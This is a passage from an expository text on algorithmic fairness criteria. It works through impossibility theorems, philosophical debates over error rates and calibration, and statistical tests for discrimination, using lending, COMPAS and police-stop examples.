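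*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a flaw in the data, though neither argument depended on it. A mistake with the two-year cut-off had left too many rearrested people in the sample. Correcting it lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and also lowers the positive predictive values, but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates.

Philosophers have since questioned whether error rates measure fairness at all, and Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that they do not. With a calibrated score, a court could equalize the false positive rates only by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, so it would sometimes jail a white defendant and release a Black defendant with the same risk. If officials instead used the score to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require Black people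 to have a higher score than white people to get the money.

This is a strong argument against treating the gap ProPublica found as proof of bias by itself, but, as Long acknowledges, it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. The scores are calibrated to rearrest, and the calibration chart would look just as good if unequal policing had biased the rearrest labels.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness

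Apart from conditional demographic parity, the criteria so far use only the group, the prediction and the outcome, and that isn't enough to tell how a score works. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two invented cases. In one, the score combines a person's financial record with group membership, because the groups repay at different rates and the extra information improves accuracy. In the other, the score is simply the person's wealth, which fully determines the chance of repayment but differs on average between the groups. Most people would call the first profiling and have less objection to the second. Yet groups, scores and outcomes occur together in exactly the same proportions in both cases, so any criterion that uses nothing else must give the same verdict on both. (Both scores are calibrated, and both fail equalized odds.)

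Two other criteria bring in more information. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, requires a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly. It assumes that someone can supply a metric, *d*(*x*, *x*′), that measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand. If *M*(*x*) is the chance that person *x* gets a loan, the rule is:

|*M*(*x*) − *M*(*x*′)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′)

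If the metric is the difference in credit scores, applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 may differ in their chance of a loan by at most 2 percentage points. A threshold at 0.5 breaks this rule because it refuses the first applicant and approves the second. The lender would need something like a lottery in which each person's chance of approval equals their score. With the scores in the table above, this lottery would on average approve 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, so individual fairness does not guarantee demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues prove that it guarantees parity only when the two groups are close to each other under the metric.

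The metric is the weak point of this approach, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying one is among the hardest parts. They suggest that a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one, with the metric public and open to revision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) objects that people who count as similar in one context may not in another, and that the rule gives no guidance on how to treat people who are dissimilar. If a metric undervalued one group's achievements, decisions based on it would too.

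Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group. For someone in group B with features *x*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write the condition in a form equivalent to this:

P(*ŷ*₍ₐ₌A₎ = 1 | *x*, *a* = B) = P(*ŷ*₍ₐ₌B₎ = 1 | *x*, *a* = B)

The subscript marks the group we imagine the person to belong to. Group membership may have affected the person's other features, so changing the group can change those features too. The criterion therefore assumes a causal model, a set of equations describing how the variables affect one another. The analyst uses the person's data to infer the background factors that group membership did not affect, switches the group, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

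Kusner and colleagues give a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. One racial group also prefers red cars but drives no more aggressively than anyone else. Let *u* be aggressiveness, let *a* be 1 for that group and 0 for others, and let the preference for red be *x* = *u* + *a*. An insurer that prices by *x* alone overcharges the group, even though it ignores race. It can price fairly by using *a* to calculate *x* − *a* = *u* and charging for aggressiveness itself.

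Even a perfect prediction can violate counterfactual fairness. If a prejudiced employer turns down a job applicant who then defaults on a loan as a result, the applicant's group membership helped cause the default. A lender that predicted every such default would satisfy equal opportunity but not counterfactual fairness.

Nobody can observe a counterfactual world, and two analysts with different causal models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that analysts must first decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and what to hold fixed in them. It is unclear, for example, what schooling or income a particular Black applicant would have had if they were white.

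Researchers also disagree about whether counterfactual fairness is a new criterion. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that it is not, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that view. Kusner and colleagues' usual method relies only on factors that group membership does not affect, so if those factors are equally common in both groups, the selection rates will match, as demographic parity requires. But matching rates do not imply counterfactual fairness, since a lender can match them by choosing applicants at random in one group.

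### Which measures researchers use

In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler (2026) searched three databases for peer-reviewed work published between January 2015 and March 2025, and analysed 312 articles on the fairness of algorithms applied to real data. The articles used 144 mathematically distinct measures, with a median of three per article. Sixty of the measures are calculated from tables of correct and incorrect predictions like the lender's, and these accounted for 787 of the 989 uses. Equalized odds and demographic parity were among the most commonly used measures.

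Few articles made a case for the measures they chose.

| Reason for choosing the measures | Articles |
|---|---|
| Earlier work had used them | 235 (75.3%) |
| A plausible argument, without evidence | 32 (10.3%) |
| Evidence that they suited the case | 15 (4.8%) |
| The article replicated an earlier study | 11 (3.5%) |

The articles did somewhat better at justifying their overall approach to fairness. By the survey's standards, 118 of them (37.8 percent) justified it fully, for example with a law, an ethical theory or evidence about the setting. The survey covers published research, so it is a poor guide to what companies measure internally. Grading the justifications also involves some judgement, but the gap between 235 and 15 is too wide for that to matter much.

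With so many measures available, an organisation can report only the ones on which it does well, a practice that Putman and colleagues call fairness washing. The lender could truthfully report that it gives creditworthy applicants the same chance in both groups and that its approvals are equally reliable, while leaving out its impact ratio of 0.67. People subject to these decisions might choose a different measure, but researchers rarely ask them. Only two of the 312 articles involved anyone affected by the algorithm in the analysis, and both involved people who used it to make decisions about others.

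## Why can the criteria not all be met at once?

The lender's true positive rate and positive predictive value are 80 percent in both groups, but its false positive rate is 30 percent in group A and 13.3 percent in group B. Better data or a fairer-minded lender could not have closed this gap while keeping the other two rates at 80 percent, because the three rates are arithmetically related.

### One equation for three rates

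*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the equation, which follows from the table of decisions. For a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, TPR, FPR and PPV are the true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value.

1. In this group, *pN* people would repay. The lender approves a share TPR of them, which makes TPR × *pN* true positives.
2. True positives are a share PPV of everyone the lender approves, so each one comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
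3. The group has (1 − *p*)*N* future defaulters. Dividing the number of false positives by this number gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out.

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Group A: 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.30

Group B: 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.133

Only the first factor, the odds of repayment, differs between the groups. The odds are 1.5 in group A and 0.67 in group B, so group A's false positive rate must be 2.25 times group B's. At least one of the three rates must differ between the groups, though the lender can choose which.

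| Rates made equal | Approved (A, B) | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | PPV (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and PPV | 600, 400 | 80%, 80% | 30%, 13.3% | 80%, 80% |
| TPR and FPR | 600, 500 | 80%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 80%, 64% |
| FPR and PPV | 200, 300 | 26.7%, 60% | 10%, 10% | 80%, 80% |

The one exception is when everyone the lender approves repays, because the middle factor and the false positive rate are then zero in both groups. A lender that could identify 300 certain repayers in group A and 200 in group B, and approved only them, would have equal rates on all three measures. But it would still fail full sufficiency, because 43 percent of the people it refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 25 percent in group B.

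In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were rearrested. Chouldechova also found unequal error rates at the stricter cut-off that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. The equation accounts for only part of the gap in false positive rates. If predictive values and true positive rates had been equal, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, but the actual ratio was 1.9.

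### The same conflict for scores

A yes-or-no decision throws away information, so one might hope that scores escape the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that they do not. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** This is the strict version from the previous section, in which scores equal the actual chances of repayment.
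- **Balance for the positive class.** People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, 100 people who score 0.80 have scores that add up to 80, and 80 of them repay. Adding up over all the scores, the total score in a group equals the number of people who would repay. Now let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* the average score of repayers. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same for both groups, so each group must satisfy (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. For the lender's two groups, this means:

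0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.6

0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4

Each equation describes a line, and the two lines cross only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the lines would coincide, and any point on them would satisfy both equations.

The lender's calibrated scores from the previous section show the conflict. Repayers have similar average scores in both groups, 0.71 in group A and 0.68 in group B, but defaulters average 0.44 in group A and 0.22 in group B.

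The exception for perfect prediction applies only when the features fully determine the outcome. The exception for equal base rates makes the three conditions compatible but does not guarantee that they hold. In the earlier example of a job test that worked better for one group, the base rates were equal and the scores were calibrated, yet able people had an average score of 0.82 in group A and 0.52 in group B. The employer could satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone a score of 0.50, but the test would then not distinguish able applicants from the rest.

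Nothing in the proof depends on how the scores are produced. It applies just as well to a loan officer's private estimates.

### How far the conflict reaches

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The lender would need very accurate predictions to come close. If repayers had the same average score *y* in both groups, the averages for defaulters would differ by 0.83 × (1 − *y*). For this difference to be only 0.05, repayers would have to average 0.94.

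*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that calibration is sometimes compatible with one of the balance conditions if the lender gives up the other, but, oddly, the lender has to make some scores less informative. Suppose the lender wants repayers to have the same average score in both groups. It can't raise group B's average of 0.68 without better data, so it has to lower group A's. It does this by picking 27 percent of group A at random, ignoring their records and giving each of them the group's base rate, 0.60, as a score. The scores remain calibrated, and repayers now average 0.68 in both groups. But the average for defaulters in group A rises from 0.44 to 0.48, further from group B's 0.22.

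Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated scores would meet the condition with fewer errors if the scores for the worse-predicted group can't be improved. They dislike the result because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and because chance determines whose records are used.

In other cases, calibration cannot be combined with even one condition on errors. The lender cannot equalize the average scores of defaulters, because group A's average is 0.44 and group B's is only 0.40 even under the least informative calibrated score, which gives everyone 0.40. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to equalize the average COMPAS scores of defendants who were not rearrested. They also prove that if the lender wants to meet calibration and two different conditions on errors, even approximately, its predictions must again be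 close to perfect. They suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a relaxed version of both.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, ask more broadly whether any list of criteria, however long, could certify that a model is fair. In their basic setting, each criterion requires some function of a person's features, such as whether the model approves them, to have the same average in both groups. They prove that if the groups' features differ in distribution at all, then however many of these criteria a model satisfies, it violates another.

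The proof represents each group's data as a vector, using a "characteristic" kernel, which never gives two different distributions the same vector. Let *δ* be the difference between the two groups' vectors, which isn't zero if their distributions differ. Each criterion is a direction, and a model satisfies it when that direction is at right angles to *δ*. If a model satisfies every criterion on the list, one can add the criterion that points along *δ*, which the model fails because a nonzero vector is never at right angles to itself. As a simpler example, suppose everyone in group A earns $40,000, while half of group B earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000. The average incomes match, but half of group B earns less than $30,000 and nobody in group A does.

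Unlike the older theorems, this result holds even when base rates are equal, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as unfairness. If one group prefers red cars and the data include car colour, some criterion fails, even if the lender never looks at the colour and nobody would complain. The theorem therefore shows that no finite checklist can prove two groups statistically identical, but a lender who satisfies the criteria people care about may still have wronged no one. Matsui Smola and Smola consider only two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and leave out individual and causal notions of fairness. They also find that adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the worst difference a list can miss. On the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the best two criteria was too small to measure.

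More useful in practice is what they derive about the three families of criteria. When base rates differ, every pair of families conflicts.

| Pair, applied to a score | What is left |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only scores that carry no information about the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only perfect prediction |
| Independence and sufficiency | No score at all |

As the first row shows, equalized odds doesn't guarantee demographic parity. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is its base rate. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). For a lender with a TPR of 80 percent, an FPR of 30 percent and a base-rate gap of 20 percentage points, that is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. When base rates differ, the gap in selection rates disappears only if the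 lender approves future defaulters at the same rate as repayers.

### Accepting small violations

The theorems are about exact or nearly exact equality, and few people would object to a difference of a few percentage points. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that the conflict mostly goes away if small differences are allowed. They counted the arithmetically possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value, in steps of one percentage point. With no tolerance, 3,640 combinations satisfied all three criteria, all for groups with equal base rates. With a tolerance of 10 points, 199,314 did. A tolerance of 5 points still left many possibilities when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

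Bell and colleagues then turned to five real datasets, with 32 pairings of a prediction task and a way of grouping people. In 29 of them, all three criteria could be met within a small margin for at least one number of people selected. Whether this was possible depended on more than the size of the gap in base rates. No selection worked for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones. For travel times in New York, the largest gap between racial groups was wider, at 21 points, but the base rates were closer to a half, and there were solutions when selecting anywhere from 5 to 55 percent of people.

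This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search used everyone's actual outcome. It looked for a set of people with the right mix of correct and incorrect predictions, and one can nearly always assemble such a set when the outcomes are known. Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model could find it from the features alone.

A tolerance measured in percentage points is also easy to exploit. For example, the lender could hold a lottery among the people it now approves and lend to only 30 percent of them.

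| After the lottery | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 180 | 120 |
| True positive rate | 144/600 = 24% | 96/400 = 24% |
| False positive rate | 36/400 = 9% | 24/600 = 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 144/180 = 80% | 96/120 = 80% |

All three criteria now hold to within 5 points, but only because the lender refuses most of the people it used to approve. Future defaulters in group A are still 2.25 times as likely to get a loan as those in group B. Bell and colleagues observe that several criteria are easier to satisfy when few people can be selected, and attribute this to more precise predictions at the top of the list. In the lottery, the predictions are no more precise than before, and the differences between the rates shrink only because the rates themselves are smaller.

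### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) accept that no single output can generally satisfy both kinds of criteria, but a lender has two outputs, a score and a decision. They ask for the score to be calibrated and the decision to have equal error rates, with the same threshold for everyone.

This is often possible. Calibrated scores and a threshold *t* can produce a given set of decisions if, in each group, at least a share *t* of the approved people repay and less than a share *t* of the refused people would have. The lender with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent in both groups meets this condition with a threshold of 0.5. In group A, 80 percent of approved applicants repay and 30 percent of refused applicants would have. In group B, the figures are 64 and 16 percent. The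 lender can use these percentages as scores, giving approved applicants 0.80 in group A and 0.64 in group B, and refused applicants 0.30 and 0.16. These scores are calibrated, and the threshold of 0.5 reproduces the lender's decisions in both groups, so the error rates remain equal.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem still holds because it concerns equal average scores, a stricter condition than equal error rates at one threshold. Repayers' scores now average 0.70 in group A and 0.54 in group B. Reich and Vijaykumar required only equal error rates, so they could remove the differences in COMPAS error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues could not do this because they used a stricter condition.

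Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that this approach gives up predictive parity. In this example, an approval is right 80 percent of the time in one group and 64 percent in the other. The lender's original scores also predict better in group B, so it has to raise the false positive rate there without raising the true positive rate. To do this, it must refuse some people who scored 0.80 and approve others who scored 0.35 or 0.10. The new scores are calibrated only because they leave out information the lender had about those people. An applicant who lost a loan this way would have a strong complaint, even though both criteria are satisfied.

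More informative features widen the range of solutions, which is a reason to be wary of deleting data to make predictions fairer. When Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to lending, the lender made more profit and creditworthy people had a better chance of getting a loan than when sensitive features were left out.

### Does fairness require all of them?

A conflict between two criteria is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both. Several philosophers deny that it does. Brian Hedden's argument, from 2021, concerns people in two rooms who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It takes no notice of the room. Suppose each room has 100 people, with these coins:

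| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 60 marked 0.75, 40 marked 0.125 | 50 marked 0.60, 50 marked 0.40 |
| Expected heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads (positive predictions) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 45/50 = 90% | 30/50 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 15/50 = 30% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 45/60 = 75% | 30/50 = 60% |

The argument then runs as follows.

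1. The algorithm is fair to the people in both rooms. It judges each person only by their coin, and nobody could predict the tosses better.
2. It violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity.
3. If fairness required a criterion, no fair algorithm could violate it.
4. Therefore fairness requires none of these criteria.

Calibration still holds because the score is the true chance. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems don't explain the violations. Hedden allows that a violation may still be evidence that something is unfair, even if it isn't unfair in itself.

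The steps are valid, and I see no plausible way to reject the third, so the argument depends on the first. That step is convincing for coins with true labels, but no lender can read a person's chance of repayment off a label. Suppose the coins in room B were marked 0.60 and 0.40 only because somebody had tested them carelessly, and a proper test would have told them apart much better. Every number in the table could stay the same, yet the people in room B would have a real grievance. *People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes, similarly concedes that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but argues that Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today and that some of the criteria might be necessary for some of the most common ones.

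Calibration poses its own difficulty because everyone belongs to many groups. As with selection rates, a score can be calibrated for each sex and each race but not for any combination of the two. This happens if a lender gives everyone in four equally large subgroups a score of 0.50, and 70 percent of white women and Black men repay but only 30 percent of white men and Black women do. Someone has to decide which groups count, because calibration cannot be required in every possible group. The people who will repay are also a group, and the only calibrated score for them is 1.

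### Against equal false positive rates

Long, whose objection to error rates came up in the COMPAS dispute, also makes a more general argument using a grading example. A teacher marks two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them wrong, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them wrong, so 80 percent of the Bs are correct in each section. But the false positive rate, here the share of A papers that receive a B, is 10 percent in section 1 (2/20) and 40 percent in section 2 (4/10).

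Filbert, who wrote an A paper in section 2 and received a B, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that he has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where a B was just as likely to be a mistake. In outline:

1. A higher false positive rate in one's own group is no reason to prefer to belong to the other group.
2. If a difference gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain that the difference makes the procedure unfair.
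3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.
4. Therefore unequal false positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair to a group.

The first premise is the weak one. Long measures Filbert's risk as 20 percent, but this is the chance that a paper deserved an A given that it received a B. A student who has written an A paper and is waiting for the grade would want to know the chance of receiving a B, which is 10 percent in section 1 and 40 percent in section 2. The best defence of the premise is that the teacher looks only at the paper, so Filbert's would have received the same B in either section. That seems right, but it means that the A papers in section 2 must on average look weaker to this teacher than those in section 1. Students in section 2 have no grounds for complaint if their A papers really are closer to the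 borderline, but they do if the marking scheme undervalues something they do well, in which case their higher false positive rate was a sign of the problem.

Long explains why equal false positive rates seem so reasonable. Suppose 150 people are known to be suited to a trip that has room for 120. The fair way to choose is a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance, so suitable men and suitable women would be excluded at equal rates. But a court does not know which defendants will stay out of trouble, and can only act on its estimate of their risk. Long also accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. For instance, needless detention may do more harm in a community where it is already common, which would justify a higher threshold for detention there. On this view, the threshold should depend on how much harm an error does to the people concerned, regardless of their group's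 base rate.

### In defence of error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), law professor Deborah Hellman argues that the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a better measure of fairness than equal predictive accuracy. Equal predictive accuracy ensures that a score means the same thing for each group, so it bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant. Hellman argues that fairness is usually about what the judge does, and the ratio bears on how the two kinds of error are traded off. If a court wrongly detains many people in one group for each person it wrongly releases, and does the opposite in another group, it may be treating wrongful detention as less serious for the first group.

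For the lender, this ratio is 1 in both groups. In the COMPAS data, it is 805/532, or 1.5, for Black defendants and 349/461, or 0.8, for white defendants.

The ratio of false positives to false negatives can mislead, though. If the lender lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, it would make 328 false positives and 8 false negatives in group A, a ratio of 41, but 132 false positives and 52 false negatives in group B, a ratio of 2.5. It would still be applying one threshold to calibrated scores and taking the same risks with everyone. The ratios differ because far more people in group A score 0.35. This counts against treating unequal ratios as unfair in themselves. It is consistent with Hellman's claim that they give us a reason to suspect unfairness, since that suspicion allows for an innocent explanation.

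That makes her view compatible with Long's and Hedden's on error rates. The sharper disagreement is about calibration, which Long considers necessary once the thresholds are right. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that it isn't necessary. We don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, the paper argues, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

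Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, think that whether fairness requires calibration depends on the case. They use a philosophical definition in which discrimination involves treating people worse because they belong to a socially significant group, and usually leaves that group worse off. In one of their cases, a recommendation system gives scores that are not calibrated between groups, and members of one group can expect to do worse as a result, which is discrimination. In the other, a decision-maker also uses uncalibrated scores, but the error rates are equal and, given what is at stake, neither group ends up worse off. An argument that fairness requires calibration in the first case therefore does not automatically apply to the second.

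## When is a disparity evidence of discrimination?

A lender with an impact ratio of 0.67 may be holding group B to a higher standard, or perhaps a smaller share of group B's applicants would repay. Both explanations can produce the same selection rates, so researchers compare applicants who are similar on legitimate lending criteria, check how often approved applicants in each group repay, or change the name on an application to see whether the decision changes. These are the results for the lender from the earlier sections.

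| Test | What the analyst compares | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Raw selection rates | All applicants in each group | 60% and 40% approved |
| Adjusted rates | Applicants with the same score | No difference, because there is one threshold |
| Outcome test | Repayment among approved applicants | 80% in both groups |
| Name change | The same application under two names | No difference, if the model does not use names |

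Only the raw rates differ. Many economists would conclude that the lender does not discriminate, because they follow Gary Becker's 1957 definition of discrimination as a double standard, in effect a different threshold for each group. Disparate impact does not require a double standard, so a test that correctly finds none may not settle the legal question.

### Adjusting for legitimate factors

Analysts usually adjust a comparison with regression, which estimates the gap that remains between people who match on every factor the analyst includes. The lender described earlier treated high earners alike in both groups but approved more of group A because group A had more high earners. An analyst with income data would find no gap, but one without it would find a gap of 20 points and might accuse the loan officers of favouring group A. Statisticians call this mistake omitted-variable bias. It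 is hard to avoid because a dataset rarely contains everything the decision-maker knew.

Adjusting for more factors can cause the opposite mistake, included-variable bias. Suppose a lender approves everyone from certain postcodes and nobody from the rest, and 60 percent of group A but only 40 percent of group B live in the approved ones. Applicants from the same postcode always get the same decision, so adjusting for postcode removes the whole gap in approval rates, even if postcodes have nothing to do with repayment. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) points out that this kind of adjustment would conceal redlining, the historical practice of denying mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would have hidden much of the disparity in *Griggs* in the same way.

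An ordinary regression of approvals on income and postcode uses the same arithmetic for both factors. It does not measure how well each factor predicts repayment, which is what matters. Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression to measure this.

1. Use all the available information, including group membership, to estimate each person's chance of the outcome.
2. Compare the decisions for people in different groups who have the same estimated chance, without adjusting for anything else.
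3. Work out how much the result would change if some unrecorded factor had influenced both the decisions and the outcomes.

A postcode now counts only to the extent that it predicts repayment.

In 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011, officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were therefore about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups. Adjusting for everything recorded before the frisk reduced the ratio to about 1.2. But the white people stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon (an estimated 2.7 percent, compared with 1.5 percent of Black people), and among people with the same estimated risk the ratio was substantially higher than 1.2.

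A simulation in the same paper shows why the two methods disagree. Jung and colleagues generated ten million artificial stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the circumstances of the stop but not directly on race. An ordinary regression that included all the factors correctly found almost no direct effect of race. Yet among pedestrians with the same risk of having a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white pedestrians, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. The simulated officers were reacting to circumstances that poorly predicted who had a weapon, much as Duke Power relied on diplomas that poorly predicted job performance.

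Risk adjustment works well for frisks because the aim is clear and officers record whether they found a weapon. It works less well when the label is biased. Adjusting bail decisions for the risk of rearrest, for example, would treat any bias in policing as a real difference in risk. Risk adjustment is also limited by selective labels, since nobody knows what officers would have found on the people they did not frisk. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) found similar disparities at equal risk in about 1.5 million California stops from 2022. It cautions that proving illegal disparate impact in court would require further scrutiny of police practices.

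### Outcome tests and infra-marginality

Becker's outcome test can be used without knowing what the decision-maker saw. If approved borrowers in group B default less often than those in group A, the lender has apparently held group B to a higher standard. The test is popular because it needs little data, but it can indicate discrimination even when the lender has not discriminated.

Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact risk and approves anyone whose chance of default is 10 percent or less.

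| Chance of default | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 200 | Approve |
| 8% | 300 | 600 | Approve |
| 20% | 200 | 200 | Refuse |

The lender approves 800 people in each group. In group A, 34 of them are expected to default (10 of the safest 500 and 24 of the other 300), or 4.25 percent. In group B, 52 are expected to default, or 6.5 percent. The lender would appear too lenient with group B under an outcome test, even though it makes the same decision for any two people with the same risk.

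A double standard would show up at the margin, as a difference between the groups in the risk of the riskiest people the lender will approve. Here that risk is 8 percent in both groups. The average also includes people well inside the threshold, and group A has more very safe borrowers, so the groups' averages can differ even under a single standard. This is the problem of infra-marginality. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that false positive rates and other error rates have the same problem, and that they reflect the shapes of the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

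The outcome test can also miss discrimination. If the lender rejected half of group B's eligible applicants at random, the rest would still have a default rate of about 6.5 percent.

Estimating the risk distributions and the thresholds together can avoid the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) applies this method to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and finds that the simple outcome test can be misleading in practice. The results depend partly on the assumed shapes of the distributions, because the data alone do not determine the thresholds.

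Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the outcome test with the raw selection rates. They prove that if a lender approves group B less often, and approved members of group B repay more often, then group B faces a higher threshold. The proof requires that group B's share among applicants with the same chance of repayment either keeps rising or keeps falling as that chance increases.

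To see why the result holds, suppose group B does not face a higher threshold.

- If group B has the better risks overall, the lender will approve it at least as often as group A, so the selection rates won't point to discrimination against it.
- If group B has the worse risks overall, its approved members will repay no more often than group A's, so the outcome test won't.

Both tests can therefore point to discrimination against group B only if its threshold really is higher.

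The condition fails for the lender in the running example. At a threshold of 0.3, the lender approves 92 percent of group A and 48 percent of group B. Of those approved, 64 percent of group A and 72.5 percent of group B repay. Both tests therefore indicate a higher threshold for group B, even though the lender applies the same one to both groups. The condition fails because group B's share of applicants falls and then rises as the score increases, from 87 percent at a score of 0.10 to 20 percent at 0.35 and 40 percent at 0.80.

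Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, bar exams, bail and police stops. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies. Discrimination here means applying a lower threshold for searching one group than another. The test indicates it when officers search a group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. The test showed widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people. Comparing both search rates and success rates gives stronger evidence than comparing either alone, but not proof, because the condition holds only approximately.

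### The audit of fintech loans

Loans with individual interest rates allow a better outcome test. If a lender prices risk correctly, riskier borrowers pay enough extra interest to make up for their extra defaults. The lender should then earn about the same return from each group even if default rates differ.

Coots and colleagues ran this test on 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large American online platform issued in 2019. Software made all the approval and pricing decisions, without using race or gender. The researchers had all the risk variables in the platform's model, along with each borrower's monthly payments. The platform had estimated borrowers' race with BISG and their gender from first names. The researchers used the payments to calculate the annual rate of return on the money lent to each group.

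| Borrowers | Average interest rate | Default rate | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Interest rates and returns suggest opposite conclusions about whether the platform treated Black borrowers worse than white ones. Black borrowers paid 0.8 percentage points more, but the higher rate did not fully cover the higher losses on their loans. Women paid almost the same rate as men although they defaulted less, so the platform earned more from them.

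Two innocent explanations for the unequal returns do not seem to fit the evidence. The first is that a cautious lender wants higher returns on risky loans and so might accept lower ones from safer groups. Black borrowers and men, however, were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's own targets called for higher returns from them. The second is that these borrowers shopped around more and accepted only good offers. Coots and colleagues used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what returns would have been if everyone had taken the first loan they were offered, and found the same gaps.

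Miscalibration is the more likely cause. The platform would not share its risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same variables, again without race or gender. Their model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's interest rates fit this explanation, because among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men.

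A second model that included the race and gender estimates was calibrated for every group. It was hardly better at ranking borrowers by risk (the probability that it ranked a defaulter as riskier than a repayer rose from 0.665 to 0.667), but it would have changed who got loans and at what interest rate. Approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and rise by about 1.5 points for women and 1 point for the other racial groups. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. Coots and colleagues present this only as an illustration, because American lending law does not let lenders use race or gender in this way.

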